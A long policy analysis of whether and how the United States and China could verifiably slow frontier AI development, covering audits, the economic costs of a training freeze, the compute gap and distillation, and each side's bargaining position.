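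The largest group of US government experts on AI testing works at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI has a yearly budget of $15 million, while its British equivalent has almost $90 million, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

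The National Security Agency has more money and influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency is a logical choice for early talks with China. The Energy Department may be better. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for knowledge that could help spread nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks, but he has a small staff and his department has little background in AI.

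In China, the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army can all claim some authority over AI. Asia Society finds no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Delo adds that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models or inspect their internal logs.

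Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a layered arrangement in which expert bodies exchange test methods under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, outlines a similar arrangement, with a coordinating group that has subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Participants in either arrangement could discuss inspections, but each government would still have to give someone the legal power to enter a data centre.

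Domestic audits could supply part of the evidence without foreign visitors. An American auditor would see an American company's secrets, a Chinese auditor would see a Chinese company's, and the two governments would exchange only the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels that would standardise what an audit can conclude. A shared scale would help officials in Beijing interpret an American certificate, which would mean little to them if they did not know what the auditor had examined. The paper also recommends auditing systems that companies use only internally, where the Hugging Face attack began, and concludes that the field needs many more qualified auditors and credible oversight of them.

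Existing American rules provide little of this. No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo, though some states have such laws. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September asks for independent audits or evaluations, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* notes that the accord creates no enforceable federal requirement. Amodei's evaluators would have much better access, but they also depend on the companies' consent.

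Chinese regulators have stronger powers on paper. They can inspect a company's training data and algorithms when it offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But the rules apply to public services, so they would not clearly cover a model that a company kept for its own research. They also don't give independent evaluators a continuing role during development.

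If each country audits its own companies, it needs some way to know that the other's auditors are honest. *How to Catch a GPU* does not model this problem, and it warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block inspections before any technical limit does. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that reports by developers cannot replace outside verification. As one compromise, the foreign government could choose at random which log entries the domestic auditor must check, and receive the cryptographic proofs directly. In the data centre example, Beijing could pick thirty entries from an American company's log, and an American auditor would handle everything secret. Beijing would still need its own evidence that the log covered every chip.

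## What would limits cost companies and their customers?

Limits on frontier AI would cost AI companies the revenue from models they could no longer release. Data centre owners would earn less on chips they had already bought or ordered. Users would get some benefits later or never, such as a better programming assistant or a new drug. The size of these losses depends on how much of AI's value comes from new models rather than from better use of existing ones, which nobody has measured well.

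### What existing models could still earn

Many businesses have barely begun to use the models they can already buy. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of US firms used AI and, eight months later, that 22 percent did, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Large companies are further along. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. If most firms have yet to profit from today's models, they could gain a good deal without new ones.

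Some of the best evidence on why the gains lag comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The total gain rose to 140 percent with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and to 180 percent with agents that work alone. Finished software increased much less, with 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*. The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot release software themselves. App stores received more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

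The researchers blame the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and testing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution, H is the human one, and both start at 1. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity. If A rises to 2.8, a gain of 180 percent, output rises by only 24 percent. Even with unlimited AI effort, it could rise by no more than 26 percent until people got more done too.

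Given these numbers, a better coding model would add little, so users would lose little without it. That changes if the next model can do the reviewing and testing. It would then raise H as well as A, and the freeze would deny users a model that removes the bottleneck. The researchers expect better AI to take over some of these steps.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, thinks most users may soon stop caring which model is best. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier developers to carmakers raising the top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. He expects the best models to matter for cybersecurity, espionage and some advanced research. Governments are also most likely to want limits in those areas.

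Some developers already choose cheaper models over better ones. By July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter discussion that attributes their popularity to price. OpenRouter's users are not typical, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models.

A limit need not stop prices from falling either. If better methods let a 20-billion-parameter model match one with 100 billion, the cost of computing each answer drops by about 80 percent. A training cap would allow this as long as the smaller model's training stayed under the cap. Finke notes that models would also keep getting more capable under a cap.

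### Income that depends on new releases

The two leading American developers have grown very fast while releasing one model after another. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In September 2026, Axios reported that it was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). That figure is doubtful, because Axios relied on unnamed sources and The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion seven weeks earlier. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, a source told Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

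None of these figures is audited. They also don't show how much customers paid for new abilities and how much they would have paid anyway as more of them adopted AI. The growth is consistent with a strong dependence on new models but doesn't prove it.

AI models don't hold the lead for long. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four days later it was tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 53 points, on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month that model led with 58. Furman notes that customers can switch between ChatGPT and Claude fairly easily, unlike users of Facebook, who had to be where their friends were. A company that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued would probably lose customers within months.

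A deal that bound every frontier developer would mostly remove the danger of losing business to rivals. Each company takes some of the money it makes from a new model from its competitors, and none would lose that money if they all stopped together. Estimates of what stopping alone would cost one company are therefore too high for a joint freeze.

Investors, however, have already committed money in the expectation that models will become much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These totals include buildings and equipment for other purposes, and they do not separate chips for training models from chips for serving customers.

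AI Proem says most of this spending is funded by debt and depends on a few AI developers as customers. If that is right, a freeze could also hurt lenders and landlords that don't develop AI themselves. Furman thinks the companies' valuations and spending make sense only if one firm can take most of the market, which he considers far from certain. Some of the losses that investors would blame on a deal might therefore have happened without one.

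### A two-year freeze

Suppose the United States and China ban new frontier training for two years but let companies keep selling existing models and building applications on them. One developer has annual revenue of $60 billion when the freeze begins. Without the freeze, its revenue would have been $120 billion in the first year and $240 billion in the second. It must pay $40 billion in the first year and $80 billion in the second under contracts for chips and data centres that it cannot cancel. At the start, serving its customers takes half of the first year's capacity, and their use of chips then changes in proportion to revenue. These figures are invented, though the starting revenue is close to what the press has reported for the two leading developers.

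| Revenue during the freeze | Two-year revenue | Revenue lost | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by half each year | $225 billion | $135 billion | $45 billion |
| Stays flat | $120 billion | $240 billion | $80 billion |
| Falls by a quarter each year | $79 billion | $281 billion | $94 billion |

The last two columns should not be added together. The company would have spent part of the lost revenue on research, data and electricity that it no longer needs, but it has to pay for the idle chips either way. A company with steady sales might make more cash during a freeze than before, because it would not be paying to develop a successor. Part of that saving would last. ChinaTalk points out that frontier developers pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell much more cheaply months later.

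The developer's shareholders would still lose heavily, because they paid for growth. Chipmakers would too, because their customers would have more chips than they could use, and so would any start-up that had raised money to build its first frontier model. Data-centre owners would lose if the developer could not pay its rent. Even in the table's best case, the developer would leave more than two-fifths of its second-year capacity idle.

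Businesses that use AI would gain from some of this. Owners of idle chips would have to cut their prices to find customers, so a bank could run its programming assistant more cheaply. A software company that builds on other firms' models would have two years without a new release making its product obsolete. The drug company in the earlier example could rent chips at a discount to improve an existing model, but it could not train the large one it wanted.

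Prices are hard to predict, partly because they would depend on how the treaty defines the frontier. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If the freeze let other companies train models as good as the best existing one, many could catch up with the leaders within the first year, and the leaders would have to lower their prices. If it held every company at its current level, the leaders could charge customers extra for their better models for the full two years.

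An economic model by Li Gan of Texas A&M University allows a rough estimate of the loss to users. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the monthly value of AI services to be proportional to

√(quality × compute used for customers)

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI takes another 18 months to overtake top human experts at nearly everything, and the quality of its answers rises tenfold. Compute doubles every six months, and the developer uses 45 percent of it to serve customers. These assumptions come largely from the AI Futures Project's forecasts and Gan's illustrative figures, not from measurements.

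If a two-year freeze began at that point and the developer gave all its compute to customers, the value of its services would immediately rise by 49 percent, since √(1 ÷ 0.45) is about 1.49. Customers would be better off than at full speed for about the first 13 months, until quality on the full-speed path had risen enough to outweigh the extra compute. By the end of the second year, they would be getting less than half the value they would have had at full speed. Over the whole two years, they would lose about 30 percent of the value.

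If the developer then followed the full-speed path two years late, the loss over five years would be only about a tenth. By then it would have sixteen times as much compute and could follow the path with about 3 percent of it, leaving almost all the rest for customers. But this assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate during the freeze, which investors might well refuse to fund. The scenario exaggerates the loss if AI would have improved more slowly than it assumes, because customers would have missed out on less.

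### Would the money go to China?

An American company might object that it would lose customers to Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk accepts that American labs would lose revenue if the United States slowed down, but concludes that this revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese labs.

80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of them give their best models away and struggle to make money. Suppose an American retailer that spends $1 million a year on a closed American model switches to a free Chinese one and pays an American cloud provider $100,000 a year to run it. The retailer saves $900,000 a year, the American developer loses $1 million in revenue, and the Chinese developer gains a user but no revenue.

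The Chinese company may still gain influence. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) describes a scenario in which Western AI companies retreat to expensive products and government contracts after a financial crash, and Chinese companies win developing countries and other neglected markets with cheaper models. A freeze that left American developers short of cash could cause a similar retreat. The risk is smaller if the freeze also binds Chinese developers, and larger if American firms respond to lost growth by raising prices. Chinese companies would gain market share first and revenue only later, if at all.

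### Lives and growth forgone

Delay could do the most harm to people who die before advanced AI can help them. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, expects a safe one to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million over a two-year freeze.

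His simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, while a freeze only changes the date.

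Whether a two-year delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so about 5 percent of people would die while waiting. If launching advanced AI today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the delay would have to cut that chance to about 16 percent to break even. If today's risk were 5 percent, it would have to fall to about 0.3 percent.

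But the constant rate makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. The 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 1 in 130 people a year, or 1.5 percent of the world's population over two years. A two-year delay therefore breaks even if it cuts a 20 percent risk to 19 percent, or a 5 percent risk to 3.7 percent. Two years of safety research could plausibly achieve that reduction, but it might also achieve nothing, and no one knows how to measure the risk to within a percentage point.

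Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. In a reply under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. Giving weight to future generations makes extinction far worse and so favours waiting longer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

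In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often some delay, usually of months or a few years and late in the process. He expects safety research to move fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, so he advises reaching that point quickly and then slowing down. On this view, a freeze today would come too early, and people who found it pointless might refuse a more useful one later. He also warns that a pause could cause a recession and make countries more hostile to each other. The MIRI team would reject the late pause because the dangerous system would already exist.

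A delay could also slow economic growth, which some economists think makes people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage of technology, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

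This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one against an AI deal. Their 2024 result concerns an acceleration across all sectors, while a freeze on frontier training would let vaccine research and most other work continue. They also allow for exceptions when acceleration directly adds to the risk. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) describes one such case. If the danger comes from each new experiment, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if the danger rises faster than the pace of experiments, because people running many at once make more mistakes, going faster adds risk. Amodei and the employees who signed the pacing statement fear something like this about automated AI research.

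The argument about richer societies also depends on whether governments can act on their wish for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) names a lack of coordination as one thing that could stop them from spending enough on safety. The race between the United States and China is an example of such a failure, so a deal would help the mechanism Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on.

Limits on AI could also delay protection from other dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI is a large part of that risk, and to increase it if other threats are larger. For instance, a safe superintelligence might prevent an engineered pandemic, so someone who worries more about pandemics than about AI has a reason to want it sooner.

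How much a delay improves safety depends mostly on what companies do with the time. Gan distinguishes the risk from using a given model, which accumulates every month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. By itself, slowing down prolongs the first and leaves the second unchanged. In Gan's scenario, a rule that stretched the 18-month path to 30 months would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research produced nothing. If the research worked as well as the scenario assumes, a one-year pause at the start, with the capability researchers' chips moved to safety work, would cut the probability from 75 to 15 percent.

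The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project and is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk is lower, the pause could reduce it by less, but customers would give up just as much.

The cost of limits varies a great deal with their design. The strictest plan that Gan examines uses every chip for safety research for a year, and after that every chip not needed for development. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. Under a milder plan, they lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but about half of it in the first two years. That plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as assumed.

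Chips freed by a freeze cannot serve customers and do safety research at the same time. In Gan's scenario, giving them all to customers halves the usual rate of safety learning, while moving the research chips to safety work more than doubles it. A two-year freeze in which companies sold more of their existing products would be the easiest for the industry to accept, but it would improve safety the least for the same delay.

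## Would both countries accept the same rules?

The same limit would affect the two countries differently. The United States is ahead in capital and compute, while China is ahead in open-weight models, electricity generation and the use of AI in government and industry, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. A cap on training compute would take away much of the American advantage and leave China's strengths intact. A ban on publishing the parameters of capable models would mainly hurt China, because its developers rely heavily on open release. Either government could propose a rule that sounds neutral but does most of its harm to the other.

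The two countries may also want different things from AI. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), private investment drives American work on bigger models and agents, while state planning drives Chinese work, which leads in physical applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that people associated with the United States invented and spread almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If he is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington assumes by accepting a ceiling on frontier training. The same work warns that China may start racing anyway if it comes to believe the story.

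### What a sixteenfold gap is worth

The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting the chips Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk takes this estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. Chinese models actually trail by about seven months. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 months.

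Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the gap is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead from compute alone is

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R

If American labs gave up half their compute and Chinese labs none, R would fall to 8 and the lead from compute would eventually fall to 9.75 months. Halving American compute again would eventually cut that lead to 6.5 months.

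It is less clear how much of that lead would survive distillation. If distillation always cuts the lead by 6.5 months, the United States would be 3.25 months ahead after one halving and level after two. If it always cuts the lead by half, the United States would be about 4.9 months ahead after one halving and 3.25 after two. The second assumption seems more realistic for a small lead, since there is less to copy from a rival that is only slightly ahead.

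The 13-month figure is consistent with two earlier estimates. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve three-fold, the combined gain is about twelvefold a year, and covering a sixteenfold gap takes about 13 months. If methods improve six-fold a year, it takes only about 10 months. If a slowdown kept everyone from adding compute while methods still improved three-fold a year, covering the same gap would take about 30 months. The American lead would then look much longer in months, although neither country's models had become better relative to the other's.

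ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain from more than distillation, because they also hear which techniques work and sometimes steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology, where a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team had limited public information but knew that such a model was possible.

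American developers are trying to stop others from distilling their models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers can also hide a model's reasoning, but the code it writes and the actions it takes remain visible, and Chinese labs can check that code with tests and train on it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can freely distil from its models. A safeguard that stops nine out of ten developers may therefore achieve little.

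The seven-month gap covers only released models. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American labs often use their best models internally before selling them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warns that the gap may be widening because the United States has many unreleased models.

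### An equal cap, a proportional cut and a delay

Suppose American labs have 1,600 units of compute and Chinese labs have 100. Capping each country at 100 units would take 1,500 units from the American labs and none from the Chinese labs. R, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, would fall from 16 to 1, and the American lead would disappear as China caught up. The US government would object, and so would everyone who had paid for the 1,500 units.

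An equal cap on the size of each training run would be milder. American labs could not train a larger model than Chinese labs could, but they could use their spare chips to run experiments and serve customers. They would probably keep some lead this way, which would make the cap easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

With a proportional cut, each country would give up the same share. If both gave up half, American labs would have 800 units and Chinese labs 50, so R would still be 16 and the lead from compute would still be 13 months. Beijing would object that the deal made China's second place permanent. Chinese labs would also struggle more with the loss, since 50 units may be too few to both train a good model and serve customers.

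The two governments would also argue about the starting figures. According to McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, a fiftyfold gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects a six- or sevenfold gap in 2027 under current or looser policies. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. But a proportional cut needs one agreed baseline, and a government that expected the cut would hurry to build data centres before the counting date.

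A longer delay before release would not restrict anyone's compute. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead internally and seven months ahead in released models, and they start holding every new model for an extra six months while still developing at full speed. If Chinese labs don't slow down, the gap customers see will shrink to one month. If Chinese labs lose six months because they have nothing new to copy, that gap will stay at seven months and the internal gap will grow to fifteen.

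If the rule bound both countries, Chinese models would also reach customers six months later. Customers would then see a gap of between seven and thirteen months. American companies would object to losing sales. Chinese companies would object more strongly, because they would also lose fresh models to learn from and the ability to release as quickly as they do now.

| Rule for both countries | Compute ratio | American lead | Who would object most |
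|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap on total compute | Falls from 16 to 1 | Runs out over time | Washington, American developers and their investors |
| Proportional cut | Stays at 16 | Stays about the same | Beijing and Chinese developers |
| Six-month delay before release | Stays at 16 | Grows by up to six months | Chinese developers, then American sellers of model access |

A natural compromise would restrict American labs more than Chinese ones. If American labs gave up half their compute and Chinese labs stopped growing theirs, the United States would keep a lead of three to five months after distillation. Washington might consider that lead too small and Beijing might consider it too large, but both would give up something without losing everything.

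### Could the United States go first?

The arithmetic above supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead, at least for one halving of its compute. But a country that halts completely and never restarts will eventually fall behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a follower six months behind, which initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's advances, would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to borrow.

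A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose the follower starts at the leader's old pace, and the borrowed part of its speed shrinks in proportion to the gap. It then catches up after

(6 ÷ 0.81) × ln(1 ÷ 0.19) ≈ 12.3 months.

From then on, China moves at 19 percent of its previous pace and needs about 32 more months to get six months ahead. On these assumptions, the United States could stop for a year without losing first place. The assumptions may be too favorable to the United States, however, because a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead could put more money and chips into its own research.

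Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks Congress and the executive branch could be willing to constrain AI progress very soon, "deal with China or not". He recommends preparing three tools: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they can make at a time. Without these tools, he expects officials to do something cruder, such as shutting down a lab or banning all new models.

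Lighter rules cost even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives examples such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether a model can attack critical infrastructure. These cost very little compared with a training run. Their low cost is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would make the US lose the race to China, but it doesn't address a cap on compute.

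josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a unilateral slowdown fails as a matter of game theory. The usual argument runs that if one country slows and the other keeps going, the second gains an advantage and the danger remains. It assumes that the second country's speed doesn't depend on the first. ChinaTalk's evidence on distillation weakens that assumption without removing it, since Chinese labs would still make some progress by themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that domestic pacing rules can raise the risk for the whole world. This could happen if the more careful country slowed down and the less careful one caught up.

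### Pressure and second place

McGuire supports talks with China, but only about safety. He says that at the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. As long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, he expects it to refuse any limit that would prevent that.

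McGuire considers three ways to change this. Washington could let China catch up and hope that it kept its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962. Nine months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on a hotline and a limited test ban. Or Washington could close the gaps in its export controls, which he thinks would extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, even if it had to accept limits too. He prefers this third option, which he calls "maximum pressure".

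The compute formula suggests that McGuire's lower figure of 18 months would be hard to reach. If Chinese labs lost all foreign chips and R rose to 50, the lead from compute would be about 18 months, but distillation would cut it to about 12. To keep the full 18, the United States would have to stop distillation as well as every sale, rental and smuggling route, and the American chips already in China would still work. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. That would add about three months to the lead.

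The pressure might also weaken over time. In Rhodium Group's projections under strict controls, the gap reaches 17-fold by 2030 if China's own chip production grows slowly, but shrinks to 5-fold if it grows well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips (how fast they move data to and from memory) has improved by about 24 percent a year since 2017, compared with about 13 percent for other chips. Controls on advanced memory may slow this improvement. A government that used maximum pressure would have to secure an agreement before China stopped needing foreign chips.

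McGuire's evidence about Chinese intentions is stronger than his forecast. He says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they say Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would forgo the advantages of AI. If Bessent described the November understanding on military decisions correctly, the two presidents have since gone a little further than McGuire expected, though they have put nothing in writing.

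In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from a similar view of Beijing but conclude that a pacing deal must be mutual, because they think China will never agree to one that leaves it permanently in second place. They would have the United States prepare to threaten China with "throttling", then give up that threat in exchange for pacing. McGuire would instead use pressure to widen the gap until China felt too weak to refuse, and he would exclude export controls from the negotiations. Goldstein and Salib want pressure to make refusal more harmful to China, while still offering terms that a proud rival could accept.

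The American threat may be hard to believe. Trump backed down from last year's trade war after massive and effective Chinese retaliation, according to GZERO Media. Beijing can restrict rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that the American AI boom also depends on Chinese components for data centres. If Beijing withheld these goods in response to American pressure, American AI would slow down without any agreement, and manufacturers with no connection to AI would also lose money.

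Chinese scholars and state media describe American caution about AI as part of a contest. In an interview published by Fudan University in Shanghai, a scholar notes that three consecutive American administrations have treated China as their most important competitor in AI and have treated advanced chips as a matter of national security. Another Fudan University text discusses the Frontier Model Forum, which American companies founded for safety research and now also use to share information about Chinese distillation, a topic that was not on its public agenda. This helps explain why a Chinese official might suspect that a safety proposal is really about competition.

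Amodei's plan met the same suspicion in September. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge has some basis, because in November Amodei again proposed coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies should build a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "neck-and-neck" contest. Chinese officials who describe AI as a shared asset and a means of development are asking for the technology that these controls deny them.

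McGuire thinks a large gap between the two countries makes a deal easier, because the weaker one will want protection. Goldstein and Salib think a permanent gap makes a deal impossible, because the weaker country will want to escape it. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that a deal between equals holds only if a country that broke it would need a long lead before gaining a decisive advantage. If a few weeks' lead were enough, the two could not trust each other. Whether both countries would accept the same rules therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into power over a rival, which nobody has measured.

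### What Washington could offer

Chips are the obvious thing to trade. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a post on an independent blog, says that before the September summit Beijing wanted looser export controls and relief from the ban on advanced memory. By May, the United States had already reopened some sales, clearing about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, with a 25 percent tariff, according to a Reuters report the post cites. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Beijing told its firms to pause their orders and use Chinese chips.

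Beijing's refusal shows that permission to buy chips may be worth less to China than it seems. A Chinese company that depends on H200s can lose its supply whenever Washington changes its mind. Memory and chipmaking equipment would be more attractive because they would help China make its own chips. Washington is less likely to offer them for the same reason.

Chips are also an awkward incentive for restraint because the buyer keeps them if it breaks the deal. Ten firms with 75,000 H200s each would have 750,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days at the rate used in the earlier examples. Renting out access to the chips would be safer for the seller. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington lets Chinese companies use American chips through large American cloud providers, which could monitor the work and cut off a customer. China would then get much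 more compute, and the gap would fall from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold by 2030.

The United States would give up less by sharing older models. Scher and Thiergart include this possibility in one of several short stories about possible futures. In this story, an American company builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will quickly produce a superintelligence and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a war, the two governments sign a mostly one-sided agreement in which China checks that American AI is advancing slowly. China has few chips, so inspectors spend most of their time in the United States. To compensate for a lead it cannot match, China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

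The story shows that a deal can be fair without having the same rules for both countries. The country with the most dangerous technology could accept the most inspectors, much as the owner of a large chemical plant does. But in the story the United States signs only under the threat of nuclear war, and Scher and Thiergart call their stories plausible rather than likely. Without such a threat, a president would have to explain to Congress why Chinese inspectors could enter American data centres while American inspectors saw far less of China.

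An offer of older models would also have to be fairly generous. Chinese labs are about seven months behind, so a year-old American model would give them little they could not already build. A three-month-old model would be worth having, but Chinese labs would have reason to distill it, and Washington would be giving away much of the lead it wanted to protect. Ordinary users might still benefit. A Chinese hospital could use an American model it cannot officially get today, if Beijing changed its policy to allow it. MacCarthy reports that China has approved no American models and recently told users to remove Anthropic's.

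Money would be the easiest benefit to withdraw. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic paid 5 percent of their revenue into a fund for China for as long as it kept the deal. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as those two, so the fund would equal half of the Chinese companies' revenue. Although large for the industry, that sum would be modest for the Chinese state, whose main concern is unlikely to be money. American voters would also have to accept payments to a rival. Joint projects in medicine or cheaper access to applications might be easier to defend, because both countries could point to patients who had benefited.

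### The export rule of November 2026

Days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, however, the US Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access mentioned earlier, which limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how American controls stopped China from buying the best chips in the early 2020s, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's biggest importers of them. Chinese companies rented time on those chips instead. The department now claims that its 2023 rule already forbade this, which surprised many of the companies involved.

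A supplier needs a licence above a limit of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips in linked data centres are counted together. At the rate used earlier, 750 chips would take 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. The rule therefore allows small projects but blocks large ones, at least for a company that cannot combine chips from many unconnected sites.

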